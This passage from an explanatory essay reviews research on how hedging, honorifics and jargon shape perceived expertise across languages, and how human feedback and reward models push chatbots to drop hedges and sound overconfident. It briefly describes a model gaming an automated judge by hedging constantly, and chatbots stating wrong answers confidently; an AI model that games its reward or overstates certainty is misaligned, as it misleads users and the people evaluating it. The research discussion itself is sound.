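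- a general statement, such as "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events"
- the same finding in the past tense
- a hedged version with "might" or "the study suggests".

Readers rated hedged findings 0.14 points less credible than general statements on a five-point scale, and findings in the past tense 0.05 points more credible. Both effects are small. Like hedging, though, the past tense limits a claim, because it only reports what happened in one study, so readers were evidently not just favoring the boldest wording.

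Peters and colleagues also asked which wording would best report a finding. Among human participants, 64% chose "this study suggests", 16% the past tense and 6% the general statement, whereas ChatGPT-5 chose the general statement 52% of the time. Many participants disliked "might", which one said "doesn't need any study at all". Peters and colleagues suggest that this dislike explains why hedged findings scored lower even though most people preferred "suggests". Another possible reason is that the two tasks differed. People may recommend cautious wording when asked about it, but find a bolder version more convincing when they read it.

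The amount of hedging matters too. Kranich and Bicsár describe a 1997 experiment in which hedges made readers more open to controversial ideas and made authors seem warmer, but readers who thought there were too many hedges began to doubt the author's competence. A chatbot that hedges every sentence could therefore seem less competent than one that hedges a single uncertain claim.

The right amount of hedging may depend on the community. According to *Some linguistic and pragmatic considerations affecting science reporting in English*, a commentary on scientific writing, non-native speakers who leave out hedges sound overconfident in English. This is an observation about manuscripts, not a measurement of readers' reactions. To show that German readers, for example, reward directness more than English readers do, researchers would need to give both groups equivalent texts and ask how competent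 the authors seem, because counts of hedges in each language don't measure readers' judgments.

### Honorifics and formal address

In English, a doctor can say "Take this medicine" to a child or to a professor, but German, Korean and Japanese speakers have to choose a form that reflects their relationship to the listener.

| Language | Familiar | Polite | More deferential |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | *Nimm* | *Nehmen Sie* | – |
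| Korean | *Meogeo* | *Deuseyo* | *Deusipsio* |
| Japanese | *Nonde* | *Nonde kudasai* | *O-nomi kudasai* |

German marks the difference mainly with the pronoun, using *du* for friends, family and children and *Sie* for most other people. Korean marks it with verb endings, and sometimes with a different verb, as in the table. Japanese has an elaborate system of respectful and humble forms called *keigo*. Speakers also add endings to names, such as *-san* or the more respectful *-sama*. Tenzer and colleagues describe Japanese speakers as constantly assessing rank and closeness and adjusting their language to protect their own standing and the other person's.

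A chatbot talking to a user in these languages therefore has to choose too, though it can sometimes avoid the choice by not addressing the user. Reference works in Korean and Japanese do this with plain verb endings, which sound informal in conversation but neutral in an encyclopaedia.

These forms express respect and distance, and are only indirectly connected with expertise. Even where everyone notices formality, more formal speech need not be a sign of greater expertise. A doctor who uses *du* to an adult stranger may seem rude or unprofessional without seeming ignorant. Deference can even suggest less expertise, because people generally speak more deferentially to those above them. A junior employee may use more *keigo* than the senior specialist who checks the work.

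Experiments have to measure competence separately from good manners. Tenzer and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to translate five American workplace emails into Japanese, and varied how much they told it about the recipient and Japanese norms. Fifty native speakers then rated whether the tone was appropriate and how likely they would be to comply with the request. They could give an email a high score because it suited the situation, without thinking the writer especially knowledgeable.

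In *Tailoring Generative AI Chatbots for Multiethnic Communities in Disaster Preparedness Communication* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2024), 441 Black, Hispanic and white Florida residents talked to GPT-4 chatbots about preparing for hurricanes. They found the formal chatbots more credible and the informal ones friendlier. People who found a chatbot more credible were also more inclined to seek and share information about hurricanes.

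Zhao and colleagues describe formal style as authoritative and structured, and informal style as casual and colloquial. These styles differ in more ways than *du* and *Sie* do, so people may have responded to the structure or the vocabulary. They may also expect more authority from official advice about a hurricane than from advice about a recipe. The experiment is reasonable evidence that an official-sounding tone can raise credibility in one American state, but it provides little evidence about honorifics. A closer test would change only the pronoun in a German answer, or only the verb endings in a Korean one, and ask readers how much they think the writer knows.

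### Technical and obscure wording

Oppenheimer (2006), in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, tested whether long words make writers seem intelligent. When he replaced words in students' application essays with longer synonyms, readers judged the writers less intelligent. Clumsy replacements might have caused this, but readers also thought more highly of a dissertation writer after he replaced long words in the abstract with shorter ones.

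Texts in a hard-to-read font also made their authors seem less intelligent, so readers probably blame the author when a text takes effort to read. When the difficulty had an obvious outside cause, such as a printer low on toner, readers stopped blaming the author and even overcorrected in the author's favour.

This seems to conflict with Zimmermann and Jucks's finding that medical jargon made experts look more competent to German readers. But the two studies tested different things, so they do not show that Germans admire difficult language and Americans do not. Medical experts use the word "antihypertensive", so it is some evidence of training, whereas a writer could have found Oppenheimer's long synonyms in a thesaurus. The ratings also measured different qualities, since a reader may credit someone with medical knowledge without thinking them clever.

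The source of a text also affects how readers judge a difficult text. Hoogeveen and colleagues (2022), in *The Einstein effect provides global evidence for scientific source credibility effects*, showed 10,195 people in 24 countries obscure, meaningless statements attributed to either a scientist or a spiritual guru. In every country, people gave more credibility to the scientist. The preference was weaker among more religious people, but they still favoured the scientist overall.

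This is unusually broad evidence that a scientific source makes nonsense more believable. It does not show that obscurity itself helps, because the experiment had no clear statements to compare with the obscure ones. The result also fits Oppenheimer's. Someone who can't follow a text may blame the writer's prose or their own lack of knowledge, and a scientist's name makes it easier to blame their own lack of knowledge. How readers treat an obscure answer from a chatbot may therefore depend on whether they think of the chatbot as something like a scientist.

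Readers' habits might also differ between academic traditions. The linguist Michael Clyne compared academic texts in English and German in 1987 and found that the German ones digressed more and were less orderly. According to Clyne, English-speaking academics expect the writer to make a text readable, whereas German academics expect the reader to work harder to understand it. Germans brought up on such prose might be slower to blame the author when a text is difficult. However, Clyne studied how academics wrote, and readers can tolerate difficult prose without admiring it. Zimmermann and Jucks's German readers also judged experts less favourably in some ways for using jargon, which doesn't suggest a general taste for difficult prose.

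### Are national styles just stereotypes?

Sceptics can object that "direct Germans" and "polite Japanese" are stereotypes, even when word counts are cited to support them. Cultural explanations can easily be made to fit opposite findings. *Author stance and engagement in research articles on educational equity* summarises earlier research that attributes Chinese authors' avoidance of displays of confidence to their respect for modesty. It also cites research that attributes Chinese authors' greater assertiveness to Confucius's belief that truth is self-evident. If Chinese culture can explain both findings, it can't be used to predict how confident Chinese authors will sound.

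National labels can also be hard to apply. Kranich and Bicsár quote a slogan-like line from the DaimlerChrysler letter as typically American, but the company came from a merger of a German and an American firm and had its headquarters in Stuttgart.

Comparisons also depend on which countries researchers choose. American company letters look tentative beside German ones. Xie and colleagues mention research in which American chief executives seemed fond of strengtheners, while Chinese ones balanced them with hedges. These studies counted different things, but they suggest that anyone who calls American business writing cautious or confident should say what it is being compared with.

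Writing also varies a good deal within a country:

- **Field and period.** Xie and colleagues describe a study of four fields between 1965 and 2015, in which strengtheners became more common in electrical engineering but less common in applied linguistics, sociology and biology.
- **Generation.** Sriuranpong, in *Interpersonal Styles and Linguistic Strategies in Articles*, found that German scholars of language and literature often refer to themselves as *ich* ("I"), contrary to an older German academic convention.
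- **Medium.** Reviewers use more hedges and strengtheners on academic blogs than in journals, according to research that Xie and colleagues cite.
- **Journal.** In Xie and colleagues' own data, hedging among authors in China ranged from 8.7 to 11.1 per 1,000 words between groups of journals of different rank. That spread is almost as large as the gap between the Chinese and English-speaking groups.

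Credibility ratings also vary with the reader's training. In the experiment by Peters and colleagues, psychologists and biomedical researchers rated general statements 0.22 and 0.24 points less credible than laypeople did. Both gaps are larger than the 0.14 points that a finding lost when it was hedged, so samples from two countries could easily disagree because one contained more scientists.

The objection does not explain every difference between languages. In the English conclusions that Deng and He studied, authors in linguistics and sociology used about 64 hedges per 10,000 words and those in engineering and biology about 56, a far smaller gap than the one between English and Chinese. Xie and colleagues also found more hedging by authors in China at every level of journal, although the difference was statistically significant at only two of the four levels. The mistake in the stereotype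 is treating a difference in one kind of text as a trait of a whole people and assuming that readers share their experts' habits.

The table below rates the evidence for each cue. "Use" means what experts write, and "reward" means how readers judge it.

| Cue | Languages compared | Type of evidence | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedging (use) | English and German | Counts in popular science and company letters | Moderate; in the letters, the gap comes almost entirely from verbs such as "we believe" |
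| Hedging (use) | English and Chinese | Counts in articles, abstracts and speech | Moderate for articles written in Chinese; mixed when both groups write in English |
| Directness and courteous hedging (use) | English and Japanese | Analysis of praise and criticism in book reviews | Moderate for reviews; weak for expert advice in general |
| Hedging (reward) | English only | Ratings of research findings | Moderate for a small loss of credibility; no comparison between languages |
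| Honorifics and formal address | Japanese, Korean and German | Grammar and social rules; Japanese ratings of tone | Strong that speakers must choose a form; weak on judged competence |
| Formal tone (reward) | English only | Chatbot experiment in Florida | Moderate for advice about hurricanes; weak beyond that |
| Technical or needlessly long words (reward) | German and English, in separate studies | Ratings of authors | Moderate within each language; weak for a difference between them |
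| Obscure text with a scientific source (reward) | Readers in 24 countries | Experiment that varied the named source | Strong for the effect of the source; none for obscurity itself |
| Difficult academic prose (use) | English and German | Analysis of academic texts | Moderate for how academics wrote in the 1980s; weak for what readers admire |

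## How raters' taste for confident answers enters a model

Peters and colleagues found a mild dislike of hedges among readers. If raters share it, training on human feedback can pass it on to a chatbot. The training has two main stages, and a short formula describes each.

### From choices to scores

The reward model learns from raters' choices between pairs of answers, A and B, and gives each answer a single number as its score. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, set out the usual way of linking scores to choices:

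P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

- P(A preferred to B) is the probability that a rater picks A.
- r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers.
- σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where e is about 2.718. It turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

The predicted chance that the rater picks A depends only on the gap between the scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when A's is 1 point higher, and 95% when A's is 3 points higher. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

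If raters see many pairs of equally accurate answers, one plain and one hedged, and pick the plain one 53% of the time, the reward model that best fits their choices scores the plain answer 0.12 higher, whatever the raters' reasons were.

The formula treats each choice as a sign of a steady preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that raters often have no settled view and form one on the spot, when surface wording can sway them. Random wavering mostly cancels out over thousands of choices, but a leaning that many raters share does not. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make this point about stressed raters. Their claim about stress is untested, but the same arithmetic applies to a shared dislike of hedges.

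### From scores to a changed chatbot

In the second stage, developers adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher on average. The scores are only an imperfect stand-in for quality, so developers also apply a penalty for drifting too far from the chatbot's earlier behaviour. If this training worked perfectly, the result for any given question would be:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

- y is a possible answer.
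- π_ref(y) is the probability that the chatbot gave this answer before the second stage, and π(y) is the probability afterwards.
- r(y) is the answer's score from the reward model.
- exp means e raised to the power in brackets.
- β is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty for drifting.
- ∝ means "is proportional to". To get probabilities, one works out the right-hand side for every possible answer and divides each result by the total.

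This stage can greatly amplify raters' slight preference. Suppose a chatbot originally gave the plain and hedged versions of an answer equally often, and the plain version scores 0.12 higher, as above. If β is 1, the trained chatbot gives the plain version 53% of the time, just as often as raters picked it. If β is 0.1, the odds of the plain version rise by a factor of exp(1.2), or about 3.3, and its share reaches 77%. If β is 0.05, the share is 92%. These values of β are illustrative, and real training does not reach the optimum exactly.

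### What crowdworkers missed in assertive answers

The best-known experiments on raters and confident wording date from 2023 and used now-obsolete models. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked five models for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Some requests included a hidden instruction to answer "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". Others told the models to sound cautious and unfamiliar with the topic, to use simple language, or to use long words and technical terms. The experiment produced 1,500 answers.

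The crowdworkers, all native English speakers, did not see the instructions. One group rated the quality of the answers from 1 to 5, a second group looked for errors, and a third rated how assertive and how complex the answers were. Quality ratings correlated with assertiveness at 0.68 and with complexity at 0.53, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

Hosking and colleagues also checked 300 of the answers. The table shows the share of answers in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

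| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers and the most in the cautious ones, but the researchers found about twice as many errors in the assertive answers as in the cautious ones. The crowdworkers had been told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but a confident tone may have persuaded some of them that they didn't need to.

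The researchers' figures are rough because each is based on about 60 answers and the people checking them knew what the study was testing. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter, which left less room for mistakes. Even so, the crowdworkers' figures moved in the opposite direction from the researchers', and a small sample is unlikely to explain all of this difference.

Complex language had no such effect. Crowdworkers found errors about equally often in simple and complex answers, while the researchers found fewer in the complex ones. Raters who favoured complex answers may therefore have been favouring better ones.

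An earlier part of the study helps explain how factual errors get past raters. When crowdworkers rated the overall quality of 900 answers, refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Crowdworkers also reported more factual errors in answers that the researchers had deliberately paired with the wrong question, although the mismatch made the answers irrelevant without making their facts false. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters quickly form an overall impression, which then affects how they judge particular errors.

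### A reward model that penalised doubt

Zhou and colleagues looked at the next stage, using models from 2023. They tested an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project on short replies to questions about capital cities. The table compares the reward model's average score for each kind of wording with how often 25 people in the United States relied on it.

| Wording | People relied on it | Reward score |
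|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | 86% | 4.03 |
| Strengthener | 89% | 0.82 |
| Hedge | 10% | −1.86 |

The reward model scored plain statements 5.89 higher than hedges. Under the first formula, σ(5.89) is about 0.997, so the model in effect predicted that a rater would pick a plain reply over a hedged one about 99.7% of the time.

Actual raters were much less one-sided than the reward model. In the four datasets behind the model, hedges appeared in 5.02% of the texts that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones. The reward model may have exaggerated the raters' mild dislike of hedges, but the test probably widened the gap too. The replies about capitals differed in little except the marker, while real answers also differ in length, content and accuracy, so a hedge rarely decides the choice alone.

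The datasets contain a bias against expressions of doubt, such as "I think", but none in favour of strengtheners, such as "I'm certain". Strengtheners were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95%) than in chosen ones (2.72%), and raters chose plain texts 9% more often than texts with strengtheners. Training on these choices should therefore mostly teach a chatbot to leave out expressions of doubt, without encouraging it to add strengtheners.

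The chatbots of 2023 behaved roughly this way. When Zhou and colleagues gave them multiple-choice questions without asking about certainty, only about 5% of the answers contained any epistemic marker. When they asked for a marker, six of the nine chatbots used significantly more strengtheners than hedges. This also fits the reward scores, which are higher for strengtheners than for hedges when a plain statement is not an option. Versions of the GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 models without human feedback training used more hedges than strengtheners, which suggests that the pattern came from this training.

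### Why a missing hedge matters to users

The American participants relied on plain statements almost as often as on statements of certainty, so leaving out hedges can lead people to rely on an answer even if the chatbot never claims to be certain. Participants were split on milder phrases, with 44% relying on "I think it's" and 64% on "I believe it's".

Zhou and colleagues then turned the task into a game of 50 questions with three new groups of 25 people. Players gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer and got nothing for looking the answer up. They learned afterwards whether each decision had been correct.

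One group played with an AI that used strengtheners only for right answers and hedges only for wrong ones. They made the best choice 97% of the time. For a second group, the AI gave five confident wrong answers among the first 20 questions, and players relied on these 73% of the time. Its wording was reliable again for the remaining 30 questions, but their accuracy recovered only to 86%. A third group saw five right answers with needless hedges and later reached 98% accuracy. In this game, overconfidence did more lasting damage than needless hedging. The groups were small and entirely American. Later work has extended the method to other languages.

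### Newer reward models still penalise hedges

Human feedback remains a popular way to train chatbots in 2026, and raters' dislike of doubt still appears in the data. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, a workshop version of *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025), examined six widely used datasets and found that five to ten simple concepts accounted for much of what was predictable about raters' choices. The concepts it found included "disfavoring uncertainty".

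In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the one Zhou and colleagues had used. They began some answers with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" and others with "The answer is", and kept everything else the same. They then measured how often each reward model scored a right answer above a wrong one. The table shows how many percentage points this accuracy fell when only the right answer had a hedge.

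| Reward model | Fall in accuracy | Fall after a correction |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (tested by Zhou and colleagues) | 9.4 | −3.6 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 | 0.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 | 1.8 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 | 0.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 | −1.5 |

The four newer reward models lost two to three times as much accuracy as the old one, perhaps partly because the old one was poor at picking right answers and so had less accuracy to lose. But the newer models also generally showed a stronger bias toward plain answers when both answers were wrong. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions, the old model scored the plain wrong answer above the hedged one 62% of the time, compared with 72% for the AllenAI model and at least 93% for the three Skywork models. The exception was the AllenAI model on another set of questions, where it usually scored the hedged wrong answer higher.

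The last column of the table shows that the bias is fairly easy to reduce. Fein and colleagues compared the reward models' internal activity for hedged and plain answers, and took the average difference as a "direction" that represents hedging. They removed that direction before the models calculated their scores. The penalty nearly vanished, and average accuracy on a broad test of reward models stayed at 70.1%.

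These results apply to open reward models and to one English hedge. Fein and colleagues did not train chatbots with the reward models, so they do not show how much the penalty affects the answers users see. They also did not trace the penalty to particular raters.

Technical vocabulary shows how a small imbalance in the data can grow. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined a sample of the data used to train one family of reward models. When only one answer in a pair contained jargon, raters had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time.

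Bharadwaj and colleagues had a model rewrite answers to add jargon while keeping other features similar. For example, "Exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure" became a sentence about "hemodynamic homeostasis". The reward models favoured the jargon much more often than people in the United States and Britain did, and disagreed with the majority of those people on over half the pairs. Raters of ordinary answers may have liked something that often comes with jargon, such as detail, and the reward models may have learned to reward the jargon instead. When the team added training pairs in which the jargon version lost, the disagreement fell by about 17 percentage points.

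### Are assertive answers simply better?

Raters who have no other information may be choosing sensibly when they prefer assertive answers. People who know a subject can usually commit to an answer, and the same was true to some extent of chatbots in 2023. When Zhou and colleagues asked them to express their certainty, answers with strengtheners were right 53% of the time, compared with 32% for answers with hedges.

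Cautious answers can also have faults unrelated to tone. When Hosking and colleagues instructed models to sound cautious, one responded to a question about sloe gin with a disclaimer that it didn't know much about that, then explained how to make regular gin instead. The instruction also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. Hosking and colleagues accept that their correlation of 0.68 cannot show whether assertiveness makes answers seem better or being good makes them seem more assertive.

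A hedge on a right answer may lead the reader to check it needlessly, so Fein and colleagues do not count it as a fault when a reward model scores an unhedged right answer above a hedged one.

However, better quality cannot fully explain the preference for assertive answers in these experiments. Crowdworkers found fewer errors in assertive answers, while the researchers found more. In the tests by Fein and colleagues, the hedge did not change the answer, yet it made reward models more likely to score a wrong answer above a right one. It also lowered the scores of wrong answers, where a warning would help the reader most. Some preference for assertive answers is reasonable, but raters and reward models favor them more than accuracy justifies.

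### Feedback from AI and from experts

Developers can replace some human raters with a language model that judges the answers. This is cheaper but does not remove the bias toward confident answers. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that every AI judge it tested, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, marked answers down for containing epistemic markers (phrases that express certainty or doubt), and more so for markers of doubt. Newer judges may behave differently.

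Some automated judges create the opposite problem, because a model could game them by hedging constantly. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes a system for training models to write image captions, in which a judge compares the claims in different captions. To prevent such gaming, the developers added a penalty. Each caption may contain some hedges, such as "possibly" and "seems", and longer captions may contain more. Every hedge beyond the allowance multiplies the reward by about 0.905, so five extra hedges reduce it by 39%. This penalty is a deliberate choice and has nothing to do with human taste, but it still treats honest and evasive excess hedges alike.

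Expert raters might do better, because they can check the content instead of relying on the tone. The gap between the crowdworkers and researchers in Hosking and colleagues' study supports this, as does Peters and colleagues' finding that scientists were more sceptical of sweeping statements than laypeople. Hosking and colleagues recommend trained raters with incentives to be careful. But neither study trained a reward model on experts' choices, so we can't tell from them whether the penalty for hedges would shrink.

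Choosing raters more carefully can change the result in other areas. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters from a dataset about harmful content, the majority verdict flipped for 18.6% of the prompts. They did not test for a bias against hedges, which even consistent raters could share.

### Rewards that a computer checks

For questions with a known answer, such as mathematics problems, developers can have a computer compare the model's final answer with the correct one, so they no longer need anyone's opinion. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) describes this as the standard way to train reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In the simplest version, described in *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026), the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

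This scheme does not penalize hedging, but it gives no credit for "I don't know." A model with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 on average by guessing and 0 by admitting ignorance. A wrong answer also scores the same whether the model is sure or unsure of it. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that when researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small Chinese model, in this way, its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and it became overconfident even when its answers were wrong. Training can therefore produce overconfidence without any human taste for confident answers.

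One remedy is to also reward models for stating their confidence accurately. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had models give a confidence figure with each answer, and added a term to the reward for how well the figure matched the result. The Brier score, a common measure of this kind, is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. When this score is subtracted from the reward, a model does best on average by stating its actual chance of being right. If that chance is 30%, the average penalty is 0.21 for stating 30% and 0.57 for stating 90%.

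Damani and colleagues found that ordinary right-or-wrong rewards made calibration worse, while their combined reward improved it. Other researchers have had to trade accuracy against calibration. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) warns that training for calibration alone may reduce accuracy. However, *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* reports a method that improved both accuracy and calibration in mathematics and programming.

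A more accurate confidence figure does not guarantee that a model's wording will match its confidence. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) compared several measures of models' internal confidence with how decisive the models sounded while reasoning. Training models to reason did not by itself make the two match more closely. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 got 63% of a set of olympiad mathematics problems right, and its reasoning scored 0.83 for decisiveness on a scale from 0 to 1. On a much harder set of expert questions it got 6% right, but its decisiveness fell only to 0.68.

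## Who the raters are and whose style their choices teach

Training can turn a slight preference shared by raters into a strong habit, so a chatbot's style may depend a good deal on who its raters are. The few surveys of raters that developers have published describe small but international groups. This is surprising if chatbots have learned one culture's way of sounding authoritative, as some worry, because we would then expect most raters to come from one place.

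### What developers have disclosed

OpenAI surveyed two of its early rater pools. The first compared summaries of Reddit posts for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), and 21 of its members answered questions about themselves. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the second pool, about 40 contractors hired through the freelancing site Upwork and the training-data supplier Scale AI to work on InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Nineteen of them answered a similar survey.

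| Nationality | Summaries, 2020 | InstructGPT, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| American | 45% | 17% |
| Filipino | 30% | 22% |
| Bangladeshi | none | 22% |
| Others | Five nationalities, 5% each | Seven nationalities, 5% each |

Americans were a minority of the respondents in both surveys, but the samples were very small. In the second survey, 22% means about four people, and more than half the contractors did not reply. Nationality aside, the respondents had much in common. About three-quarters of the InstructGPT group were under 35, nearly 90% had a degree, and they worked almost entirely in English, which made up over 96% of the data. They ranked answers and also wrote examples for the model to imitate, so their style could enter the model directly as well as through their choices.

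Less is public about the people who rated answers for Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Anthropic released an early dataset of 169,352 comparisons. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) reports that 115 people made these comparisons, all in English. The dataset does not show which rater made which choice, so outsiders can't check whether a few people's tastes dominate it.

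Commentators often mention outsourced work in Kenya when they discuss raters, but some of that work was content moderation rather than choosing the better of two answers. Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence* (2024), a repost of newspaper reporting, describes four former content moderators for ChatGPT in Nairobi who asked Kenya's government to investigate their working conditions. Their work may have had more effect on what ChatGPT will talk about than on how it words an explanation.

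Companies have also hired professional writers. In *The write stuff* (George, 2024), a journalist describes writing every week for a technology company's AI, alongside novelists, academics and other freelance journalists, for better pay than they were used to. This is one person's account, and it doesn't show how much training data comes from such writers. Specialists may catch more errors than crowdworkers, but they may also more strongly prefer polished, educated prose.

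Meta has been more open about a recent research dataset called Community Alignment. Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, report that its 3,603 raters came from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and earned between $28 and $90 an hour depending on their country and education. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. But these figures describe a dataset for researchers and don't show who rates answers for Meta's own chatbots. Juzek and Ward (2025) complain in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* that all the major companies obscure the details of how they collect feedback.

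### Raters' taste and companies' instructions

Raters' choices depend on how a company selects and instructs them, as well as on their own taste. OpenAI chose its InstructGPT contractors partly by how often they ranked answers in the same order as its researchers, with a rough cut-off of 75% agreement. It then gave them written instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. A Filipino contractor who passed the agreement test had already shown tastes fairly close to those of researchers at an American company.

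For the final evaluation of the models, OpenAI told raters to favour clear language and mark down long or rambling answers. In borderline cases, it told them to ask which answer they would rather receive from "a customer assistant who is trying to help you". A contractor in Manila and one in Ohio may picture different assistants, or both may picture the kind an American company would want.

One instruction deals with doubt. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the answer should not be "It's not totally clear", because Clinton never did. It should correct the mistake. This is good advice about false premises, but a rater could easily take it as a general lesson that vague answers are bad, and apply it where doubt is justified. (The instructions changed over the project, and raters put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness when they produced the training data.)

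The earlier instructions for summaries also called for clear and concise writing, but in the same style as the original post. A rater who followed them would reward a casual summary of a casual post, even if they disliked casual writing.

Kingsley Ugwuanyi, a linguist who studies varieties of English, argues in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (2026) that companies promote standard British or American English when they tell raters to prioritise correctness, accuracy and consistency. In this account, raters absorb these norms and end up enforcing them, even against the varieties they speak themselves. The argument is plausible, but it rests on theory and not on a study of raters at work.

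OpenAI's screened contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. A second group from the same suppliers, who had not taken the screening test, agreed about 77% of the time, so screening can't be the main reason why raters agreed. They may have already shared a taste, or some answers may have been better than others.

To tell whether raters' choices reflect their own taste or the company's instructions, researchers would have to show the same pairs of answers to raters in several countries and give the company's guidelines to only half the raters in each country. Without such a test, "one culture's register" describes the guidelines better than the raters, because American companies wrote the guidelines and the raters who applied them came from many countries.

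### The dispute over "delve"

The best-known claim that raters' own English has shaped a chatbot is about the word "delve." Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, found that "delves" appeared 0.21 times per million words in biomedical abstracts from 2020 and 14.38 times in those from 2024. They identified 21 such words that ChatGPT overused and that had become much more common for no obvious reason.

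In April 2024, the Guardian journalist Alex Hern proposed in *How cheap, outsourced labour in Africa is shaping AI English* that ChatGPT had picked up the word "delve" from examples provided by African workers (Hern, 2024). He wrote that the word is much more common in Nigerian business English than in British or American English. The same month, the American investor Paul Graham posted that "delve" was a sign that ChatGPT had written a text. Nigerians replied that they had learned such words at school and used them in formal writing long before chatbots existed. Another user pointed out that people who learn English mainly from books tend to use bookish words.

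These replies fit the idea that formal vocabulary is normal for many educated Nigerians. They don't show that Nigerians use "delve" more than other people do, and the counts of the word disagree:

- **News.** In a large collection of online news since 2010, Ugwuanyi found "delve into" most often in Asian countries such as Malaysia, India and Hong Kong. Nigeria and Ghana were not near the top.
- **Matched samples of English.** Juzek and Ward checked the International Corpus of English, which has about a million words for most varieties, and found no variety that stood out for the 21 words.
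- **Nigerian and American texts.** Chooi (2026), in *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, found the word about four times as often in a Nigerian sample as in an American one.

None of these is decisive. News differs from business correspondence, and the news collection includes articles from after 2022, some of which journalists may have written with ChatGPT. A word that occurs a few times per million will hardly show up in a million-word sample, and Chooi's Nigerian figure rests on only five occurrences.

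Raters may still have taught models to use "delve", despite Ugwuanyi's result. If the word is common in Asian English, it could have come from raters in Asia. The raters in OpenAI's 2022 survey included Filipinos, Bangladeshis and an Indian, but no Nigerians.

Chooi also counted pairs of neighbouring words that include "delve" in text from two of Meta's Llama models, before and after the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot.

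| Text | Occurrences | Per million word pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Nigerian English | 5 | 12 |
| American English | 22 | 3 |
| Llama 2, before | 1 | 4 |
| Llama 2, after | 7 | 31 |
| Llama 3.1, before | 2 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1, after | 12 | 49 |

Scale AI closed its rating platform in Nigeria between the releases of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, so Nigerians may have helped to train Llama 2 but probably not Llama 3.1. Yet the finished Llama 3.1 used "delve" more often. Use of the word increased by a larger factor in Llama 2 (eightfold, compared with sixfold in Llama 3.1), but Chooi rightly draws no conclusion from such small counts.

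### Do raters like these words?

In their first experiment, Juzek and Ward asked 201 people in India to choose between pairs of scientific abstracts. One abstract in each pair contained at least three of the overused words. When that abstract also had "delve" in its first sentence, participants tended to prefer the other one. They showed no clear preference in the remaining pairs.

Juzek and Ward suspect that some participants already knew "delve" as a sign of AI writing. If so, the experiment is weak evidence about raters in 2022, who had no reason to be wary of the word.

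Their second experiment avoided the problem. They compared two versions of Llama 3.2, one with human feedback training and one without, to find words that were more common with it. "Nuanced", for example, went from 0.6 to 51.4 occurrences per million words. They then had the trained version write hundreds of abstracts from the same notes and picked pairs of similar length, one with many of these words and one with few. They excluded abstracts containing "delve" or the other notorious words.

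This time they recruited 400 people, 90% of them from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia. After removing careless participants, they had 4,039 choices from 213 people. Participants chose the abstract with more of the favoured words 52.4% of the time, a small preference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

This is fairly good evidence that raters' choices can teach a model to overuse certain words, but it isn't evidence that African English is the cause, because the experiment had no British or American group for comparison. Juzek and Ward mention other possible reasons. Raters tend to be young, and most of the overused words were already becoming more common before chatbots appeared. Tired or hurried raters may also treat impressive words as a sign of quality, wherever they live.

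### Formal English as a sign of knowledge

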